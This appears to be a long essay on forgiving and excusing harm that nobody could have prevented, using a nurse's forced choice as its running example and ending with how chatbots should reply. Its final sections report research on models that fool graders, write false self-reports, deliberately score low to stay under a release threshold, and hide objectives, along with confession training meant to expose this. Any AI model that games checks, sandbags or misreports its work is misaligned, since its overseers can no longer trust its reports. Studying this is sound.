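The daughter of the patient who died could stop being angry with the nurse for two different reasons. She might learn that nobody could have saved her father, or she might conclude that the nurse was at fault but decide to stop holding it against them. Only the second sounds like forgiveness. Yet people often ask for forgiveness after accidents, and a nurse who can't face the family may ask a chatbot for it.

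### What a forgiver gives up

Western philosophers wrote little about forgiveness until recently. The main exception was Joseph Butler, an English bishop, who argued in 1726 that forgiving someone rules out revenge but allows anger in proportion to the wrong. Most philosophers now think that forgiving also requires giving up resentment. Strawson wrote that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly to repudiate that attitude, and that "to forgive is to accept the repudiation and to forswear the resentment".

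Pamela Hieronymi has an influential account of why a victim might do this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a wrong conveys a threatening message about how others may treat the victim, and resentment is a protest against that message. If the wrongdoer takes the message back, the victim has nothing left to protest, although the act was still wrong and the wrongdoer still had no excuse. On this view, a forgiver must stop resenting for the right sort of reason, so taking a pill that removed the resentment would not be forgiveness. Charles Griswold also expects the wrongdoer to feel remorse and apologize, and the forgiver to stop feeling decisively superior.

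These philosophers disagree about a good deal, but they all think the forgiver still judges that the wrongdoer was to blame. Santiago Amaya, in *Forgiving as emotional distancing*, finds this puzzling, because it requires a change of heart without a change in judgment. For the nurse, it leads to an awkward conclusion:

1. To forgive people, one must judge that they are to blame for a wrong.
2. A full excuse or justification shows that they are not to blame.
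3. So nobody who accepts a full excuse or justification can also forgive.

If the daughter learns that the drug was mislabelled but thinks there is still something to forgive, she hasn't fully accepted the excuse.

David Konstan writes that "one cannot forgive an innocent person". Other philosophers think people can forgive an innocent person by mistake, just as courts sometimes punish the innocent. A daughter who wrongly believed that the nurse had been careless could sincerely forgive the nurse, and might be embarrassed when she learned the truth. But she could forgive only while she believed the nurse was at fault, so such mistakes don't explain how anyone could forgive a person they know to be innocent.

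Anyone who thinks forgiveness is sometimes right without fault must reject the first premise. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Paul Hughes and Brandon Warmke, allowed that people in moral dilemmas might do wrong without being to blame, and that others might forgive them for it.

### Forgiving someone who did the right thing

Gamlund (2009), in *A Change of Heart*, defends the possibility of forgiveness without fault, but he accepts the usual view of full excuses. If a car slides on ice that nobody could have predicted and kills a girl, her parents have nothing to forgive the driver for. The same should be true of the nurse with the mislabelled drug.

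Gamlund disagrees with the usual view mainly about justifications. In his example, a politician authorises the torture of an innocent woman because her husband, a terrorist, has hidden a nuclear bomb and will reveal its location to stop her suffering. Gamlund gives two reasons why the woman may have something to forgive even if this is the right decision.

One reason the victim of a justified harm may still have something to forgive is that she can reasonably reject the justification. Thoughtful people disagree about whether saving thousands of lives can justify torturing an innocent person, so nobody can insist that the victim agree. By contrast, a woman whose husband cancels dinner to look after his sick mother would be selfish to reject his reason, so she has nothing to forgive.

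Gamlund's other argument appeals to moral residue, and applies even if the tortured woman agrees with the decision. The politician knowingly set aside the duty not to harm her. Gamlund thinks the politician should apologise for violating that duty while maintaining that the choice was right. The woman could then say that she would have done the same and that she forgives him.

The argument from reasonable rejection is weak when applied to the nurse's forced choice. Both patients had the same claim to help, so the daughter would have to argue that the nurse should have let somebody else's father die. She would have a stronger case if her father had clearly been more likely to survive.

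The argument from residue fits better, because the nurse knew that going to one patient meant leaving the other. But the politician had an innocent person tortured to save others, while the nurse failed to reach someone who was already dying. Gamlund holds that a person has more reason to apologise when the duty they override is weightier, and few duties are weightier than the duty not to torture.

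Luc Bovens suggests that people who face such dilemmas without fault may owe an expression of regret instead of an apology. Gamlund replies that regret for the consequences ignores that the person chose them. However, the nurse can acknowledge the choice without apologising for it. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes a doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others. The doctor may owe that patient an explanation, and should perhaps listen to his protests without taking offence or arguing back, but none of this has to express contrition. This seems to describe the nurse's position better than the idea that the nurse committed a wrong that needs forgiveness.

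The self-made trap doesn't require a special theory of forgiveness, because the daughter can accept that the nurse did the right thing at the bedside and still forgive them for having left the ward. Mitigating circumstances may make this easier. Gamlund imagines a driver who has just heard that his own daughter is dead and, in his distress, fails to see a girl in the road. The girl's parents may find it easier to forgive him when they learn why he was distracted. But an explanation can also increase resentment if it reveals a selfish motive. The daughter might forgive a nurse who had left to look for help, but be angrier with one who had left to watch a football match.

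### Forgiveness as release from a debt

Some philosophers compare forgiving to cancelling a debt. When the daughter says "I forgive you", she releases the nurse from having to keep apologising and making amends, and she takes on an obligation to stop blaming the nurse. According to Warmke, she wrongs the nurse if she later blames them again.

This comparison offers a way around the puzzle, because people can owe something without being at fault. Someone who breaks a borrowed vase in an unavoidable fall may still owe the owner a replacement, and the owner can tell them not to bother. Similarly, the nurse seems to owe the family an honest account after the forced choice. If the daughter says she doesn't need it, she gives up a claim without accusing anyone. This is probably the most charitable way to understand "I forgive you" after a forced choice, though "You don't owe us anything" would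 express it better.

It is harder to release someone from a debt one doesn't know about. If the nurse in the self-made trap tells the family only that two hearts stopped at once, the daughter may say "I forgive you" without knowing that the nurse had left the ward. The daughter can hardly have released the nurse from having to apologise for leaving.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several objections to treating all forgiveness as release. People forgive the dead, who can no longer owe them anything. They often forgive without telling anyone. Many people sincerely say "I forgive you" and then find they are still struggling to forgive. Release may therefore be one of the things people call forgiveness, or only something that often goes with it.

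### Waiting for remorse, or forgiving freely

In *Forgiveness—An ordered pluralism* (2019), Miranda Fricker distinguishes two seemingly opposite kinds of forgiveness. In Moral Justice Forgiveness, the victim waits for the wrongdoer to show remorse before forgiving. In Gifted Forgiveness, the victim forgives without waiting. Her example of Gifted Forgiveness comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, in which a bishop forgives Jean Valjean for stealing his silver, and even covers for him with the police, before Valjean has shown any remorse. Valjean later changes his life.

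Fricker thinks forgiveness that waits for remorse and forgiveness given as a gift have the same basic purpose. In her view, people blame a wrongdoer to make him understand, with remorse, what he has done. Once he does, further blame has no moral use and may damage the relationship or make the victim bitter. Forgiveness frees the victim from this redundant blame. The bishop in *Les Misérables* forgives Valjean first, treating him as if he were already sorry in the hope of making him so. Fricker considers forgiveness that waits for remorse the basic kind, because forgiveness can be a gift only where people normally have to earn it.

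In the self-made trap, the daughter could choose either kind of forgiveness. She could wait for the nurse to admit leaving the ward, or forgive at once, hoping her generosity would make it easier for the nurse to be honest. *Messy Forgiveness* (2019), a reply to Fricker, points out that blame has more than one function, so forgiving an unrepentant person often removes blame that is still useful. If the nurse is still hiding the absence, the daughter's anger may be the only thing that keeps the hospital investigating.

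Neither kind of forgiveness fits the forced choice. If the daughter waits for remorse, she is waiting for the nurse to confess to something they didn't do. If she forgives without waiting, she waives a demand for remorse that the nurse never had to meet. Fricker's account suggests why forgiving may still *feel* right to her. She may have blamed the nurse for weeks before learning the facts, and her anger may persist even though she now knows it isn't justified. She needs to be free of it just as much as if the nurse had been at fault.

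### The lorry driver

The nurse may also have feelings that remain after any question of blame is settled. Williams introduced the idea of agent-regret with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver is sober, alert and driving at a safe speed, and the child runs out in front of him. A passenger in the cab would be horrified too, but only the driver can think "I killed that child". Williams expected him to feel something like self-reproach and to want to make amends.

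Sussman explains agent-regret by comparing it with ordinary regret and remorse. Ordinary regret is a wish that things had gone differently, and anyone can have it about anything, including a hot summer. Remorse involves accepting that one chose wrongly and taking on an obligation to put things right. Agent-regret resembles remorse in that only the person who did the deed can feel it, and it makes that person want to do something for the victim. But it doesn't include the belief that one was at fault. It is also personal, so even if a common insurance fund paid the parents' costs, the driver would still feel that he had to do something himself.

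Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity never to experience sentiments of this kind". He argued that we can't separate ourselves from everything we do unintentionally and still keep our identity and character as agents.

The driver and his passenger know the same facts, and the passenger would be wrong to blame the driver, so it is hard to see why the driver should blame himself. Critics can call agent-regret irrational without thinking badly of people who feel it because, as Sussman points out, an irrational feeling can be part of a good character. If the driver worked out within a minute that he had nothing to apologise for, and felt fine, he would be correct, but most people would find him disturbing. Sussman nevertheless concludes that there are good reasons to accept agent-regret as rational. He bases this on the antagonism between people that luck makes unavoidable, rather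 than on Williams's argument about agency.

Several philosophers argue that agent-regret always includes at least a suspicion of fault, as when the driver lies awake wondering whether he could have braked sooner. Jake Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, disagrees, because the driver can quickly satisfy himself that he drove safely and still feel different from a bystander. Wojtowicz also describes a member of a firing squad who believes that the convict deserves to die but regrets having killed him. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank so that each member can believe his own shot was harmless. The practice would make little sense if they could regret only the death.

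The firing squad is good evidence that people care about their own part in a death even when they don't regret the death itself, but it doesn't prove that they are right to care. Still, agent-regret need not rest on a false belief, since the driver really did kill the child. It becomes a mistake when the person goes from thinking "I did it" to thinking "I should have known". The nurse who gave the mislabelled drug can truthfully think, "I gave the first patient that drug, and the delay cost the second patient his life." In the inevitable version, nothing the nurse did made any difference, so there is much less for the nurse to feel agent-regret about.

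### Forgiving oneself

Friends will probably tell a nurse with such thoughts, "You need to forgive yourself." Gamlund thinks self-forgiveness can make sense even for the blameless driver. The driver feels as if he were morally responsible, and he may keep asking whether he could have done more, however often people tell him that he wasn't responsible. By forgiving himself, he lets go of the guilt and can carry on with his life.

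Margaret Holmgren objects that this confuses two processes. She argues that people who have done wrong can forgive themselves by facing up to it, while people with unfounded guilt need to recognise that they did nothing wrong. Gamlund replies that her objection doesn't take the driver's feelings seriously.

Holmgren seems right about guilt, which includes a belief that can be corrected by learning the facts. Her remedy is less useful for agent-regret, because the driver may already know that he did nothing wrong. He needs to live with having caused a death, and calling that "self-forgiveness" is misleading if the word suggests he did wrong.

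In the self-made trap, the nurse did do something wrong, but some philosophers deny that people can forgive themselves for wronging others. If only victims can forgive, a person who lies to a friend can't forgive themselves for it. Griswold, however, accepts self-forgiveness when the victim is dead and can't offer the forgiveness that the wrongdoer deserves. Holmgren requires the wrongdoer to have repented, apologised and made full amends, and the victim to have wrongly refused to forgive. The patient's death might satisfy Griswold's condition. But a nurse who hasn't told the family about leaving the ward would fail Holmgren's, and would sound evasive saying "I've forgiven myself".

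### What makes people forgive an accident

Psychologists have mostly studied forgiveness by asking people how far they would forgive someone. In *Children's Reactions to Apologies* (1982), Bruce Darby and Barry Schlenker told schoolchildren stories about a child who had harmed somebody. They varied how responsible the child was, how serious the harm, and how fully the child apologised, from saying nothing or a quick "excuse me" to expressing remorse and offering to help. Fuller apologies led to less blame and more forgiveness.

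Struthers, Eaton and colleagues (2008) found in *The Effects of Attributions of Intent and Apology on Forgiveness* that an apology made people more forgiving when the harm seemed unintentional, but less forgiving when it seemed deliberate. Perhaps an apology for a deliberate harm looks like an attempt to escape the consequences.

If these results apply to deaths, the family would probably welcome an apology from the nurse with the mislabelled drug, even though most philosophers think there is nothing to apologise for. But neither experiment shows that people forgive when no one is at fault. Participants who rate their forgiveness highly after an accident may only mean that they have no hard feelings, which a philosopher would call excusing. To tell forgiving from excusing, researchers would also have to ask participants whether there was anything to forgive.

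### Who can forgive

If a friend announced that she had forgiven the Spanish Inquisitors for torturing heretics, most people would wonder who she was to forgive them. Philosophers say that she lacks standing. In discussions of blame, standing usually means a right, so a hypocrite who blames others acts improperly. In discussions of forgiveness, it usually means an ability, so the friend, who lacks it, hasn't forgiven the Inquisitors at all.

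The strictest view is that only the victim can forgive, just as only a lender can cancel a loan. On a slightly broader view, people whom the wrong harmed indirectly can forgive too. The daughter could then forgive the nurse for her own suffering, but not for what happened to her father. Relatives sometimes say they forgive a killer on the victim's behalf, but it is hard to know what the victim would have wanted, and relatives may disagree.

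A chatbot that the nurse consults wasn't harmed by the nurse's absence and has no connection with the patient, so it can't forgive the nurse. If it replies "I forgive you", the nurse owes the family as much as before, and the words could do harm if the nurse takes them as a reason not to speak to the family. But a chatbot can say that forgiveness would be fitting. It might truthfully tell the nurse, "You've admitted what you did and apologised, and many people would think that's a good reason to forgive you." This is a judgment about the family's reasons, which a person can make without having the standing to forgive.

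A chatbot that imitated the dead father from his old messages would not avoid the problem. At best, it could predict that he would have forgiven the nurse, but that prediction would not be his forgiveness, just as a good prediction that a lender would have cancelled a loan doesn't cancel it.

Trudy Govier, Eve Garrard, Lucy Allais and others argue that certain third parties, and not only victims, can forgive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is most plausible when the third party has a tie to the victim or the wrongdoer, or a special commitment to fighting that kind of wrong, because the wrong then matters to them personally. A campaigner for patient safety might qualify. Training a model to give careful answers about patient safety doesn't show that the wrong matters to the model personally, so someone who argues that a model trained to protect patients has a similar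 commitment would need other evidence that it does.

### If a model can be wronged

A better objection is that the model may sometimes be the victim. Suppose the nurse wants a comforting answer and lies to the chatbot about having left the ward, or insults it when the answer isn't comforting enough. If a model can be wronged, even on the strictest view it has standing to forgive the lie or the insult.

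Whether a model can be wronged depends on whether anyone can owe it anything, and philosophers haven't settled that. Even if it can be wronged, it must also be capable of forgiving, and theories differ on what that requires. If forgiving means giving up resentment, a model must first be capable of resentment. Griswold argues on this basis that groups can't forgive. A nation can't feel resentment as a group, although it can accept an apology and be reconciled. Other philosophers reply that an organised group, such as a committee or a company, can assess whether a wrongdoer is sorry and commit itself to withholding further blame. If that is enough, a model might not need feelings to forgive either.

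An AI system would still need to be able to keep the commitment. A chatbot that has no memory of earlier conversations won't hold an insult against the nurse the next day, but this is forgetting, which most philosophers distinguish from forgiving. If training has made a model unable to hold anything against anyone, its gracious reply doesn't show that it considered whether the nurse is sorry.

Even if a model can overcome all these difficulties, it can forgive only what the nurse did to it, so forgiving the nurse's absence from the ward is still up to others.

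### Steering a model towards forgiveness

Researchers can make a language model sound more forgiving by changing its internal state, which is roughly like giving it Hieronymi's imaginary pill. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They defined forgiveness as giving second chances, moving past previous wrongs and being willing to restore trust.

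To find a "forgiveness" direction, Sun and Zhang asked the model questions under two kinds of instruction, one encouraging forgiveness and the other emphasising accountability and caution. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for forgiveness. They kept the pairs of answers in which the forgiving one scored at least 50 and the other scored less. For each pair, they subtracted the model's average internal state during the unforgiving answer from its average state during the forgiving one, then averaged these differences to get the direction. While the model played a game, they pushed its state in this direction or the opposite one, much as Yu and colleagues did with the directions from their probes. They limited the size of the pushes because stronger ones made the answers less coherent.

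The model played eight short scenarios based on five games. In the trust game, it had $100 and could send any amount to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player decided how much to return. The other player had returned nothing in an earlier round and, in one version, had apologised. In another scenario, the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a player who had taken more than a fair share.

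Pushing GPT-4.1-mini towards forgiveness raised its ratings in every game. But in the trust game, the punishment game and a game about choosing a partner, its choices became less forgiving. In the trust game, it wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent smaller amounts, around $30. Without the push, its responses tended to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and mention the possible gains from investing. Pushing it away from forgiveness had less consistent effects and raised the ratings in some scenarios.

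Sun and Zhang conclude that a model can sound forgiving without acting forgivingly, which is a useful warning to anyone who tests models only by reading what they write. However, some of the choices they count as unforgiving are compatible with forgiveness. Most philosophers think a victim can forgive someone without trusting them again, so a player who sends $30 to someone who kept everything last time may be both forgiving and sensible. In the partner game, the candidates had cheated other players or treated them fairly. On the strictest view of standing, only victims can forgive, and the model wasn't one. The punishment game is harder to reconcile with forgiveness, although many philosophers think even punishment is compatible with it.

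The ratings have a weakness too, because GPT-4.1-mini both helped select the answers that defined the direction and judged the results. The experiment also used only one small model. Its scenarios contained no accidents or forced choices, so it can't show whether the direction is related to excusing people who weren't at fault.

Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for *expecting* forgiveness from others. Pushing the model along this direction had a larger effect on its predictions of whether another player would forgive it than pushing it along the original direction did. If larger chatbots are similar, a change that makes a model sound more forgiving towards the nurse might not change its answer as much when the nurse asks, "Will the family ever forgive me?"

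## What should a model say after harm that nobody could have prevented?

A chatbot can't forgive the nurse on the family's behalf, but it still has to answer when the nurse asks, "Was it my fault?" The companies that train chatbots publish guidance on how they want their models to behave, and some of it applies directly to people who blame themselves for a death, though it leaves many questions unanswered.

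### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave, though OpenAI admits that its products don't yet fully match it. Under the October 2025 version, models should answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing the relevant laws, norms and opinions "without taking a stance". When a question involves no real moral ambiguity, they should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

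Neither rule clearly covers the nurse's question. People disagree about euthanasia because they have different values, but hardly anyone thinks a nurse is to blame for a death that nobody could have prevented. The uncertainty is mostly about what happened on the ward. A model that replied with a survey of moral opinions would stay neutral on the part of the question that most people agree about.

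OpenAI also rules out white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks, "Do you think she'll ever forgive me?" The model should explain that forgiveness is personal and that it can't predict hers, rather than say it is sure she will, and then offer to talk about rebuilding trust. Deliberately withholding a fact that would change the user's understanding also counts as lying. These rules are defaults, but a business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models can override them with explicit instructions. A nurse using a hospital's chatbot therefore has some reason to wonder what the hospital told it to leave out.

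OpenAI wants models to avoid judgment and "unrealistic reassurances" with users in distress, and not to pretend to know what the person is going through. "Judgment" here probably means a condemning tone, since OpenAI lists it alongside stigmatization and dismissiveness. If it meant any conclusion about fault, a model couldn't tell an innocent nurse that the harm wasn't their fault.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user whose father died the year before is still struggling and feels that friends are tired of hearing about it. OpenAI approves of a reply that sympathises and suggests a support group or a project in the father's memory, and rejects one that tells the user to either keep dwelling on it or move forward. Nobody in the example asks whose fault the death was, so it would help a model find the right tone for the patient's daughter, but not decide what to tell her about the nurse.

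OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the guidance that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. People who blame themselves often start from such a premise. For example, a nurse who writes "I went to the wrong bed" assumes there was a right bed to go to.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has an example closer to the nurse's case. A pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and its owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude simply to say no, but Claude can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. These remarks suit an owner who missed a subtle symptom, but for one who ignored an obvious symptom for weeks they would be true but misleading,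 because they would suggest an excuse that the owner doesn't have.

Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to moralise to people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. The nurse has asked, so a direct moral answer wouldn't be moralising. Anthropic hopes Claude will take ownership of its own mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-punishment, and show similar patience towards other people and AI systems.

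### Three replies to the nurse

Suppose the nurse writes that two patients' hearts stopped at the same moment, that no other staff were on the ward, and that the patient the nurse didn't go to has died. The nurse doesn't mention a drug, an order or an absence.

A model might say, "I'm so sorry. This wasn't your fault at all. You did everything you possibly could." The tone is right, and on these facts the nurse probably wasn't at fault. But the model can't verify that the nurse did everything possible. After a forced choice, the nurse knows this isn't literally true, because going to the other bed was possible. Reassurance that would have been the same whatever had happened is also easy to dismiss, and it gives the nurse no reasons to answer the doubts when they return.

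A reply based on hindsight might be, "Partly, yes. He died because nobody was with him. You could have called for help before you started." This is at least a serious answer, and it treats the nurse as someone accountable for a decision. A hospital reviewing the death would also want to know what might have gone differently, but those lessons aren't evidence that the nurse was at fault. Calling for help might have taken the seconds that saved the first patient, and there may have been nobody close enough to come. The reply treats a call that might have helped as one the nurse should have made, and leaves out what the nurse knew and had time to do.

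A better reply would ask about those things without making the nurse wait for an answer:

> "I'm so sorry. From what you've told me, no. You could only be at one bed, and somebody would have been alone whichever you chose. I'm assuming you were on the ward when it happened and couldn't get help in time. Is that right? Is there a particular moment you keep going back to? You may feel awful for a long time about the patient you couldn't reach, and that doesn't mean you did anything wrong."

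This reply gives a verdict and the reason for it, and allows for agent-regret without treating the feeling as an admission of guilt. Asking about a particular moment is useful because the nurse probably has one in mind, perhaps reading the label on the ampoule or hearing the superior on the telephone. The model can then address that doubt.

The order matters because a model that began with four questions about where the nurse was standing would sound like an investigator, and a frightened person might take the questions as an accusation. Even one question can sound suspicious, which is a drawback of this approach. Another drawback is that some people will keep raising new moments to examine. If the nurse has asked the same thing ten times, another careful analysis may make the worry worse, and the model would do better to say that the answer hasn't changed and suggest talking to a colleague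 or counsellor.

The nurse's answer may change the verdict or raise another question, such as whether the nurse made the usual checks on the drug or what the superior who gave the order could see. If a doctor has since said that the second patient was beyond saving, the model can rely on that, but it should be careful about concluding this itself. OpenAI lists historical counterfactuals among the questions that may have no definite answer, and whether a patient would have survived is often such a question.

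### If the nurse had left the ward

Suppose the nurse replies, "Actually, I'd been gone for an hour." The comforting reply is now wrong about the absence, and a nurse who knows this may take it as permission to keep quiet about the absence. "He died because you left" is also too strong, because the patient might have died even if the nurse had stayed, and the model doesn't know how foreseeable the emergency was or why the nurse left.

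The model could say that the nurse was wrong to leave but that the choice between the two beds was still reasonable. It should ask why the nurse left, and say that the family and the hospital need to know about the absence. The nurse may be thinking "I killed him," and this answer is less harsh than that, though less soothing than the comforting reply.

The nurse could lose a job or a licence by telling them. OpenAI's guidance is to give legal information and recommend qualified help instead of giving definitive advice. A model can reasonably suggest that the nurse speak to a union or a lawyer before writing a statement, as long as it doesn't present this as a way to avoid telling the truth.

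If the nurse never mentions being away from the ward, the model can't detect the omission, but it can make its answer conditional on the nurse having been there. "No, assuming you were on the ward when it happened" doesn't clear a nurse who was absent, whereas an unqualified "It wasn't your fault" seems to.

### If the daughter wants someone to blame

The daughter might write, "That nurse let my father die. I'm right to be angry, aren't I?" Agreeing would be the easiest way to comfort her, but it would be unfair to the nurse, who isn't in the conversation and can't object. OpenAI's rule against misleading people covers third parties as well as users, but the unfairness is the more obvious problem.

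A model might instead tell her that nobody was to blame. But it has no more evidence for this than for her accusation, and she may think it is defending the hospital.

The model can tell the daughter that anger is common after a death like her father's, and that one nurse with two dying patients might have been unable to save both. To help her find out whether that was so, it can suggest asking the hospital when each alarm sounded, where the nurse was, who else was on duty and whether one nurse was the normal number for that ward. The answers might clear the nurse but still leave grounds for a complaint against the people who wrote the rota. If the records show that nobody could have saved her father, the model should tell her so, even if she was hoping to find someone to blame.

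The model should also avoid urging her to forgive the nurse, which is her decision.

### Should a model give verdicts at all?

The best reason for a model to withhold a verdict is that it has only one side of the story. A hospital inquiry can interview the superior and check the times on the monitors, while a chatbot has a few sentences from someone with a strong interest in the answer. That person may also be unable to weigh the answer properly. A colleague who says "partly" can see the nurse's reaction and take the answer back, but a model may get no sign of how its answer affected the nurse.

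A model's errors do more harm when many people use it. OpenAI says its models interact with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask one model whether a death was their fault, and it wrongly tells 2% of them, or 2,000 people, that it was. Because they all consulted the same system, the errors may fall mostly on one kind of person. A harsh friend harms far fewer people, and other friends will usually disagree.

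Whether the nurse was at fault isn't up to the nurse, so it would be false and unhelpful for a model to reply "only you can decide". Some people would say that a model should leave moral conclusions to the user. OpenAI takes this approach when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and approves of the reply "Only you can decide what's right for you". That reply works because it is up to the user whether to continue the relationship.

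One argument for giving a verdict is that people draw conclusions when they don't get one. A nurse who asks "Was it my fault?" and gets a paragraph about how complicated these situations are will probably take the answer to be yes. If the facts in the message already show that nobody could have prevented the death, a model that doesn't say so withholds what the nurse most needs to know. Sympathy alone won't correct a false belief such as "I should have known the drug was bad".

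Victims also deserve a judgment about who is to blame. A model that never blames anyone can't tell a girl whose boyfriend shared her private pictures that he is responsible and she isn't. Staying neutral between them would be a serious failure.

OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty can help a model decide whether to give a verdict or stay silent. It ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Silence is therefore better than a wrong verdict but worse than a right one, so the choice depends on how likely the model is to be right.

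Suppose a hedged verdict does one unit of good if it is right and three units of harm if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is right, giving the verdict is better than silence when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must exceed 75%. A model that is 70% sure should ask another question first. If the nurse then confirms having been on the ward all night, the model's confidence might rise to 95%.

The numbers are invented, and different errors do different harm. Wrongly blaming the nurse may cause years of guilt, while wrongly clearing the nurse may leave the family without the truth. But the calculation shows why "never give a verdict" is a poor rule, since it would be correct only if models were nearly always too uncertain or if wrong verdicts did far more harm than right ones do good. A conditional verdict also avoids much of the problem, because "no, if you were on the ward" is still true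 if the nurse wasn't there.

Little direct evidence shows how these answers affect people. In the 2025 experiments on sycophancy, affirming replies made participants less inclined to repair a conflict, but those participants had read or discussed conflicts in which the narrator was at fault. The results are a good reason not to give a simple "no" as comfort to the nurse who left the ward, but they don't show that telling an innocent person "no" does any harm. Finding out whether such an answer relieves guilt, or makes the nurse more or less willing to speak to the family, would require a study of people who had caused or witnessed accidental harm, and none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

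### When the model makes the mistake

Models can cause harm as well as judge it. Suppose the nurse had asked a chatbot how far to dilute a drug, and it gave the wrong figure. The chatbot could have excuses similar to many of the nurse's. The manufacturer may have published the wrong figure, so the chatbot had no reason to doubt it. The hospital may have instructed it to reply with a single number and no warnings. Or the chatbot may have guessed when it could have said it didn't know, which is much harder to excuse.

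OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. Most of those principles are prohibitions, so doing nothing will usually break neither of them. Cases where doing nothing also hurts somebody are harder. A model that does nothing in such a case may have a good excuse, because its developer required it, but the developer then has to answer for the rule.

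A developer can run the same conversation again, so it is easier to find out what a model could have done than what the nurse could have done. If the model gives the correct dilution in 60 of 100 runs, it had the information, but it may not have had control, since chance may decide which answer comes out. If it is wrong every time, it may have been unable to give the right figure but still able to express doubt. An error is unavoidable in the strong sense only if the model could neither get the answer right nor recognise that it might be wrong.

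All of this assumes that people can sensibly blame a model. If they can't, the model is exempt and needs no excuse. The people who built it, sold it and chose to use it on a ward can still be blamed, and a company that never checked its figures can't clear itself by saying that the model couldn't have known.

An apology from a person usually admits a fault, expresses remorse and offers to put things right. A chatbot can admit a fault and can often help put things right. Whether it can feel remorse is unsettled, and OpenAI doesn't want its models to pretend to have feelings. OpenAI wants a model that makes a significant error to acknowledge it immediately and then correct course or ask how to proceed, and one apology is usually enough.

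When a model has given a nurse the wrong figure for a drug, saying "The figure I gave you was wrong, this is the correct one, and you should tell the doctor now if anyone has had the drug" seems more useful than three paragraphs of regret. The model should also be careful about promising that the error won't happen again, because only the developer is in a position to promise that. The promise may be false even if the model gets everything right for the rest of the conversation, since another nurse can ask the same question the next day and get the same wrong figure.

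A model's apologies lose their value if it apologizes whenever somebody complains. If a nurse misreads a correct figure from the model and the model replies, "You're right, I'm sorry, that was my mistake," it has admitted to a mistake it didn't make. The nurse could then go on misreading the figure, even though the apology may feel polite.

### Confessing without a penalty

A model that apologises readily may still hide what it did, because hiding a shortcut can earn it a better score in training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to address this by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second, separate output called a confession.

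1. The model answers a request as usual, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A further message asks the model for a report on that answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
3. Another grader scores the report for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the score for the original answer, so admitting a fault never costs the model anything.

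*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line that a model can use to turn itself in. Unlike a person who turns themselves in, the model collects a reward for confessing and also keeps whatever it gained from the misconduct.

In one example, a user asked a model for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wasn't good at counting words, and its reasoning noted that it might have to approximate. It still wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. Missing the targets may have been unavoidable and might be excusable, but the false labels aren't, because the model could have left them out or told the user that they might be wrong. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had failed to meet the requirement.

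OpenAI tested the method on tasks intended to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. If it had misbehaved in 40% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in about one in nine of those.

One experiment trained the model with a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader about the letters, so the grader missed more and more violations. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

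Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the rewards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns a higher reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, another lie might also work half the time. But a model that cheated can point to how it did so, and a grader can check one specific admission much more easily than a whole program. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns a higher reward on average than lying again.

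They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said it had failed to meet an objective, whereas before training it more often said it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. This is a useful improvement, but the model may not have become more honest. It may have been telling the truth when it said it was unsure, and training could have made it check more thoroughly.

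Results got worse on one test that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, since its developers supposedly wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't clearly say it did so to stay below the limit. A nurse would be making a similar partial confession by telling the family "I got there late" without mentioning the hour away from the ward.

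According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore least useful for the most excusable errors, since a model can't confess to a wrong dilution figure if it has no idea the figure is wrong. Confessions also don't prevent bad behaviour. They mainly help developers monitor a model, and the nurse would see one only if the hospital or the developer chose to request it and pass it on.

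Other researchers train models to admit deliberate lies. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) introduced a method in which a model learns from short conversations where it answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. The researchers later questioned models about hidden objectives. On the usual measure of detection, where 1 means the questioning catches every hidden objective without false alarms, the trained models scored 0.98 and the untrained one, which lied, scored 0. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that this training also causes more factual mistakes on some questions, so it isn't clear that the nurse would be better off with a model trained this way, even if it admits errors more readily.

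### Blaming the machine

People may not give a machine that caused a death the excuses they would give a person. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for the same tendency in cases involving driverless cars.

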